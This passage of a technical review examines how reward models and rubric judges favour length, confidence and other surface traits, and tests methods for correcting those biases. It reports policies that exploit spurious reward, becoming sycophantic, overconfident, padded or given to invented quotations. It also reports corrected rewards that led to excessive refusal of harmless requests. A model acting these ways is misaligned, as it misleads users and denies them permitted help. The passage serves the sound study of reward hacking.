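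Three frontier models then compared the trained policy with the original. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. For the comparison without rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it means the 78.4% partly reflects the instructions. Ratings from medical experts would be stronger evidence.

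A weak judge makes the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which incorrectly credited 10.3% of medical items, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. It often gave credit for meeting only part of an item's requirements, or for a passage on roughly the right topic. Medical responses became 4.1 times as long under the weaker judge and 2.8 times as long under the stronger one, while science responses became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. Each figure comes from a single training run, but responses grew more under the weaker judge in both subjects.

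### Scoring items separately or together

A developer can show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score instead of adding up separate verdicts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on medical and science questions and found that the overall score produced better policies. They suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. Both approaches beat a fixed list of generic items, such as "response is concise", applied to every prompt.

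Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on medical conversations from HealthBench and tested them on other conversations from the same benchmark. Policies trained on overall rubric scores scored 35.9% when a language model wrote the rubrics with the help of reference answers, and 34.8% when people wrote them. Policies trained with a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric scored 23.9%. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of the weight in those rubrics goes to criteria that reward the presence of something. Some of the gain over the judge without a rubric could therefore come from longer answers. Comparing the policies at equal length would help to settle this.

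A judge can also read the whole rubric at once and give a verdict on each item. This is cheaper than a separate call for every item, but it may increase halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three LLM judges both ways on samples from seven benchmarks with human labels, and its main conclusions held in both modes. One was that, on criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, which is a reason for caution about relying on several judges. For HelpSteer2, a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. Always predicting the most common ratings would have matched 60.0% of the HelpSteer2 labels, more than any of the three judges matched when scoring items separately.

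### Length growth that comes from the training loss

A policy can write longer responses even when the reward has no preference for length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced one cause to the way GRPO averages its loss. GRPO divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens in it, $|o_i|$, so every token gets a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

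If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long and 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Long wrong answers therefore get a weaker push downwards than short ones, and short correct answers get a stronger push upwards than long ones. This can happen even when the reward is 0 for every wrong answer and 1 for every correct one, whatever their length.

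Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with that reward, using GRPO, which divides by response length, and a modified version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead. Responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were also substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the published formula for PPO, an older algorithm, doesn't include it.

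Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length averaging. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this effect is modest in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, but larger in GSPO, a related algorithm. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some independent support for the mechanism. It found that a policy trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained by a similar method on correct responses only.

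To separate the two causes, a tester can vary the reward and the loss in the same experiment. This takes four training runs with the same starting policy, prompts and settings, preferably repeated with several random seeds. Suppose responses average 400 tokens at the start and reach these lengths by the end:

| | Loss divided by response length | Loss divided by a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 900 | 700 |
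| Rubric with penalties for errors and padding | 600 | 500 |

In this invented case, changing the loss shortens responses by 200 tokens under the original rubric and by 100 under the revised one. Changing the rubric shortens them by 300 tokens under the original loss and by 200 under the changed one. The original rubric therefore adds more length than the original loss, and the two reinforce each other. Even with both changes, responses grow by 100 tokens, perhaps because better answers need to be longer.

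Published studies have run the two halves of this test separately. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the judge and kept the training algorithm fixed, so the difference between 4.1-fold and 2.8-fold growth must start with the reward, although the loss may have amplified it. Liu and colleagues kept the reward fixed and changed the loss. Neither experiment can show how the reward and the loss interact.

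If four runs are impractical, a tester can track the lengths of correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts. Averaging by length should mainly lengthen the incorrect responses, while a rubric that credits extra material should lengthen responses whenever the additions satisfy more rubric items. Comparing responses to the same prompt matters because hard problems tend to produce answers that are longer and more often wrong.

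### Adding these rewards to the matrix

In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, an answer checker is one method for measuring one trait, correctness. It adds a single row, as a reward model with one score does, and applies only to prompts with checkable answers. The verdicts of the invented checker with two answer formats correlate 0.81 with true correctness (the validity value), but they also correlate 0.33 with whether the answer is in a box. True correctness correlates only 0.17 with the box, so if the checker were related to format only through correctness, we would expect a correlation of about 0.81 × 0.17 = 0.14. Calculated separately for each format, the validity value is 0.96 for boxed answers and 0.59 for answers in a sentence.

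A rubric can fill several cells if the tester groups its items by trait and scores required facts, errors and padding separately. If the same judge applies every item, these scores still count as one method, so correlations between them may reflect a halo effect. The combined reward also needs its own row. A weak correlation with errors in that row may just mean that the rubric gives errors little weight.

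The other methods in the matrix shouldn't repeat the reward's rules. If the reward and the programmatic check both read only the boxed answer, they will reject the same correct answers and appear to confirm each other. A better comparison would use a second extractor that also recognises answers in sentences, along with people who read a sample of the full responses. For a rubric reward, the human raters should judge the responses without seeing the rubric, or they may overlook the same errors and padding that the rubric doesn't cover.

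## Correcting a biased reward and testing it under optimisation

A developer can try to correct a reward that favours length or formatting by changing the training pairs, the reward model's internal activations or the final score. Most published corrections reduce the bias on the responses their developers measured. A policy trained on the corrected reward is less certain to be better, and is sometimes worse.

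### Correcting the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the worse response always had the surface trait. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither response had the trait and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response with the trait exaggerated. For jargon, each new pair contained the original chosen response and a jargon-filled version of the rejected one. They also added ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the rewrites from changing the training data too much.

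Average miscalibration, the rate of disagreement with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The results varied by trait:

| Trait | Change in miscalibration, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
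| Structure | +4.7 |

With 100 test pairs per trait, only the changes for vagueness and jargon are clearly too large to be chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The original reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers slightly less often, so training them to penalise these traits moved them away from human preferences.

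Overcorrection is likely because the new pairs never have the trait in the chosen response. Adding an equal number of pairs that do would teach the reward model to ignore the trait instead of penalising it. GPT-4o also wrote the test pairs, so the improvement may be smaller on jargon or vagueness written by other models.

Another approach is to keep the existing pairs but change their weights. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) does this using susceptibilities, which estimate how each training pair affects performance on different parts of RM-Bench. The reweighting raised hard accuracy by about as much as it lowered easy accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues point out that easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points on safety prompts that call for a helpful answer. The method had given less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, and the retrained model apparently relied less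 on elaborate style but more on refusal, even for harmless requests.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Fein and colleagues looked for the part of these activations that records length. They compared the activations $h$ for long and short correct answers to the same maths problems, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to unit size, this difference gives a direction $p$. They then removed the part of each new response's activations that lay along it:

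$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If the final layer is linear with weights $w$, this subtracts $(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$ from the score. Long responses lose reward if the model favoured length and gain reward if it penalised length, so the procedure can correct either bias.

Fein and colleagues repeated their school maths test, in which the reward model chooses between a wrong solution and a correct one that is either concise or verbose.

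| Reward model | Accuracy, verbose, before | Accuracy, verbose, after | Accuracy, concise, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | 78.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 75.5% | 81.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 75.3% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy rose 19.3 points on verbose solutions and slightly on concise ones. These gains suggest that the model could identify many of the verbose solutions as correct but had been scoring them lower because of their length.

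DeBERTa's fall in accuracy on verbose solutions, from 83.7% to 46.6%, shows that the correction worked. As the earlier test showed, its high accuracy came from preferring length, and without that preference it was near chance on both kinds of solution. Removing a bias can uncover an ability that the bias was hiding, as with AllenAI-Llama-8B, but it can't give the model an ability it lacks. A developer who judged the correction only by DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions would have rejected it and kept a reward model that couldn't recognise correct maths.

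A direction found on maths problems may not suit other prompts. On RewardBench 2, the correction reduced DeBERTa's rank correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067 but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.369 to 0.441. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised length in maths but gave longer responses higher scores on this more general benchmark, so correcting the penalty strengthened the opposite tendency. Some of the correlation may reflect real quality, but a developer worried about padded chat answers would not want it to rise.

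The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss was smaller than 5 points and found that it was, but that margin is generous, since about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

The same method worked well on hedging. Hedging the correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and the correction reduced that loss to about zero. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer almost every time on MMLU. Afterwards, its preference depended on whether it could identify the correct answer. It preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time when it could and 33.7% of the time when it couldn't.

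Sycophancy was harder to remove. On school maths questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B had got wrong on its own, the correction cut its acceptance of the user's correct suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6%. On questions it had got right, its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user overlaps with useful information in the activations, so removing one direction damages both.

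*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* proposes a narrower change, called CIRM. For each of five surface traits, CIRM finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with the trait and fixes them at their median values. The other neurons still vary with the text. The number of fixed neurons ranged from about 21,000 in a reward model called GRM (1.7% of the total) to about 1,900 in FsfairX (less than 0.1%). Most were in the early layers.

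### Subtracting the effect of length from the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every character or token. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose a more flexible version that fits a smooth curve of average reward against length across many responses, then subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from its score. This requires no retraining, but it assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the method raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models.

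The CIRM researchers compared these corrections on RM-Bench. Here are the results for FsfairX:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Calibration curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Before calibration, FsfairX did much better when the correct answer was more elaborate, and afterwards it did much better when the correct answer was plainer. Half the difference in log-odds between easy and hard accuracy went from 1.02 to −0.50, so the bias reversed and was about half as strong. The average barely moved, so a developer who looked only at that column would have missed this. CIRM avoided the reversal but left nearly all of the original bias in place.

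They also used each version of the reward to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the resulting pairs. With FsfairX, calibration raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.8% to 43.1% but lowered its ordinary win rate from 49.7% to 47.1%. CIRM raised the length-controlled rate to 39.5% and the ordinary rate to 51.2%. Calibration therefore did better when length was controlled for and CIRM did better when it wasn't, so the choice between them depends on how much of the preference for longer answers is legitimate.

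### Prompts that need a long answer

Corrections for length tend to do the most harm on prompts where a long answer is useful. A penalty that discourages padding when a user asks whether 91 is prime also discourages naming all 50 state capitals when a user asks for them.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested two corrections for length bias on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer response. One balanced the training pairs so that length favoured neither side, and the other trained a separate output to absorb the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues report that both methods reduced the correlation between length and reward but more than doubled the error rate on these prompts.

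Balancing also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy by 3.2 points. Reinforcement learning with the balanced reward shortened the policy's answers from an average of 198 tokens to 125. GPT-4o preferred this policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward in 45%.

Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the separate length output but learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. The resulting policy won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 28%, and its responses averaged 228 tokens instead of 261. This result comes from a single training run, but it supports treating length as useful on some prompts and spurious on others.

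### What a correction can do to the policy

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two policies with the same starting point, one trained on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether average true quality changed, and whether the average level of any spurious trait other than the one the developer was trying to correct changed.

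| True quality | No other spurious trait changed | Another spurious trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Success with side effects |
| Same | No effect | Substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues named their paper after substitution. A policy that can no longer earn reward by writing more may instead earn it by, for example, sounding more certain. They also show that the same correction method can fall into different categories depending on the audit set the developer fits it to.

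Their first theorem is that no score calculated on the audit set can reliably distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set. They prove this by constructing four starting policies with identical audit results but different training outcomes.

In the proof, three numbers describe each response. We can call them length, confidence and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. The original reward is their sum, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. In the audit set, the three are unrelated. In the starting policies' responses, length has a correlation $\rho_{LC}$ with confidence and $\rho_{LQ}$ with quality. At the optimum, removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's averages by

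$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

If the starting policy's longer responses tend to be better, rewarding length had been raising quality indirectly, and the correction stops that. With $\beta = 1$, the four cases are:

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
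| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by 1 in all four cases, so checking that the policy writes shorter responses doesn't distinguish them either.

$\rho_{LC}$ is positive in the published proof but negative in this table, so confidence falls in the proof's example of substitution. That still counts as substitution because the definition covers any change in another spurious trait, including an improvement. The argument also holds with the sign reversed, and the negative sign better illustrates one bias replacing another.

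The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It assumes that training reaches the optimum for the given $\beta$, and that the audit set doesn't come from the starting policy. If the audit set does come from the starting policy and the tester knows $\beta$, they can weight each response by $e^{R/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy will do. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

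Audit scores can still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, optimised policies against each one, and judged the results with the other reward models. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. A developer can reasonably use an audit to reject bad corrections, but not to confirm that a promising one works.

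By the second theorem, a tester can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every other spurious trait in both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem also assumes a complete list of spurious traits and a perfect measure of quality, which no tester has, so it is most useful as a specification of what to measure.

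### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the policies on questions that weren't in the training data, including TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions with free-form answers.

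| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
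| Correct answers abandoned after the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In the fourth row, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so ordinary RLHF doesn't explain them. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

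Lamparth and colleagues describe this as substitution, and it meets their definition, but most of the increase in overconfidence came from lower accuracy. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and higher confidence accounts for only 0.04 of that. The experiment also doesn't show that the policy earned extra reward by sounding confident. This is plausible, since the reward model scores hedging lower and hedges take up words, but the penalty might have harmed accuracy in some other way and raised confidence incidentally. Lamparth and colleagues suggest checking whether confidence predicts reward among the trained policy's responses of similar length.

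The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give a margin of about 0.03, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the four runs. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

A different side effect appeared when Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar penalty on three larger policies with another reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policies' quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. Miao and colleagues showed the excessive refusal only with examples and didn't compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

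### A calibration that passed the audit and failed within prompts

Lamparth and colleagues also retested the calibration curve on five reward models. For each AlpacaEval prompt, they sampled 64 responses from a small Llama model and selected the response that each reward model scored highest, before and after the correction. Pooled across prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so by that measure the calibration nearly eliminated length bias.

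The results were different under best-of-n sampling, which compares only responses to the same prompt. The table also includes Fein and colleagues' method of removing a direction, this time fitted to AlpacaEval responses. The length-controlled win rates compare the responses chosen after each correction with those the same reward model chose before correction.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | After calibration | After removing a direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing a direction |
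|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, four of the five models favoured shorter responses to the same prompt. Three of them had favoured longer ones before, and the fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, had already favoured shorter ones but now did so more strongly.

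The earlier example with six answers shows how this can happen. Within each prompt, every 10 extra words lowered the reward by 1 point, but pooling the prompts produced an upward trend of about 0.27 points per 10 words. Subtracting a straight line with that slope brings the pooled correlation to zero but increases the penalty within each prompt from 1 to 1.27 points per 10 words. Fitting the correction to differences between responses to the same prompt would avoid this error.

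On school maths problems, calibration pushed the correlations the other way, and all five models ended up favouring longer solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B's best-of-n accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other four models' accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

The within-prompt correlation is a better diagnostic than the pooled one, but it doesn't measure quality. After calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest preference for short responses but also the highest win rate of the calibrated models. Removing a direction left AllenAI-Llama-8B with almost no correlation and the lowest win rate in the table. The win rates for calibration are weak evidence of either harm or benefit, because they are all within two points of 50% and length-controlled win rates can themselves shift with length.

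The comparison may also favour the direction method, which Fein and Lamparth developed. They fitted it to long and short responses to the same prompts, but fitted the calibration curve to pooled responses. They ran the calibration with one standard setting, as its developers had, without tuning it for each reward model.

### Testing a correction with policies

The theorems and experiments suggest a procedure for testing a corrected reward:

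1. Choose at least two starting policies from different model families, and list the traits to track. For a length correction, the list should include length, stated confidence, sycophancy and formatting.
2. Measure the spread of scores on the audit set before and after the correction. If the correction halves every gap between scores, training at the same $\beta$ will have the same effect as doubling $\beta$ with the original gaps.
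3. Sample many responses to each prompt from each starting policy. Let the original and corrected rewards each choose one, and compare the chosen responses on every listed trait and on accuracy.
4. Run short training runs with both rewards, using several random seeds, and make the same comparisons between the trained policies.
5. If accuracy or quality falls, repeat the test with a weaker version of the correction.

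Best-of-n sampling takes less compute than training and will catch many problems, but it can select only from responses the starting policy already produces. Training can make rare behaviours common, so a correction that passes step 3 still needs step 4.

The last step helps to identify why a correction fails. If subtracting half of the estimated length effect improves quality but subtracting all of it reduces quality, the full correction was too strong. If no correction strength improves quality, the correction has probably removed something that contributes to quality, as may happen with prompts that need long answers.

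Confidence and sycophancy belong on the list because both are linked to length. Hedged answers usually need more words, so a length penalty can discourage hedging. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. A correction that favours short responses could therefore also favour agreement, although their training experiment found no clear change in sycophancy.

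The quality measure must be independent of the reward, for the same reason that the methods in the matrix must be. Questions with known answers are the safest choice where they suit the task, and careful human raters can judge quality on other tasks. The accuracy test should include both free-form and multiple-choice questions, since the drop in accuracy on TriviaQA did not appear on MMLU.

The audit set also needs to be varied, because the style benchmarks in *BIASREDUCER*, another 2026 paper on correcting reward models, ranked different models highest.

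Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting reward bias and found that none reported enough to certify success by this standard. Five had evidence of quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the retest above, and one was Fein and colleagues' own method. Another 12 reported better policies but did not track a full set of other traits. The remaining 13 didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on the policy's quality. Many of these methods may work well, but their published results can't rule out side effects or substitution.

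A developer who follows the whole procedure can still rule out substitution only among the traits on the list. An automated search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested 17 candidate traits on the reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used for training. It found 10 that the model rewarded and a strong LLM judge disfavoured, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official. Few testers would think to list a made-up quotation as a surface trait, so it is worth running such a search on the trained policy's responses and having people read a sample of them.
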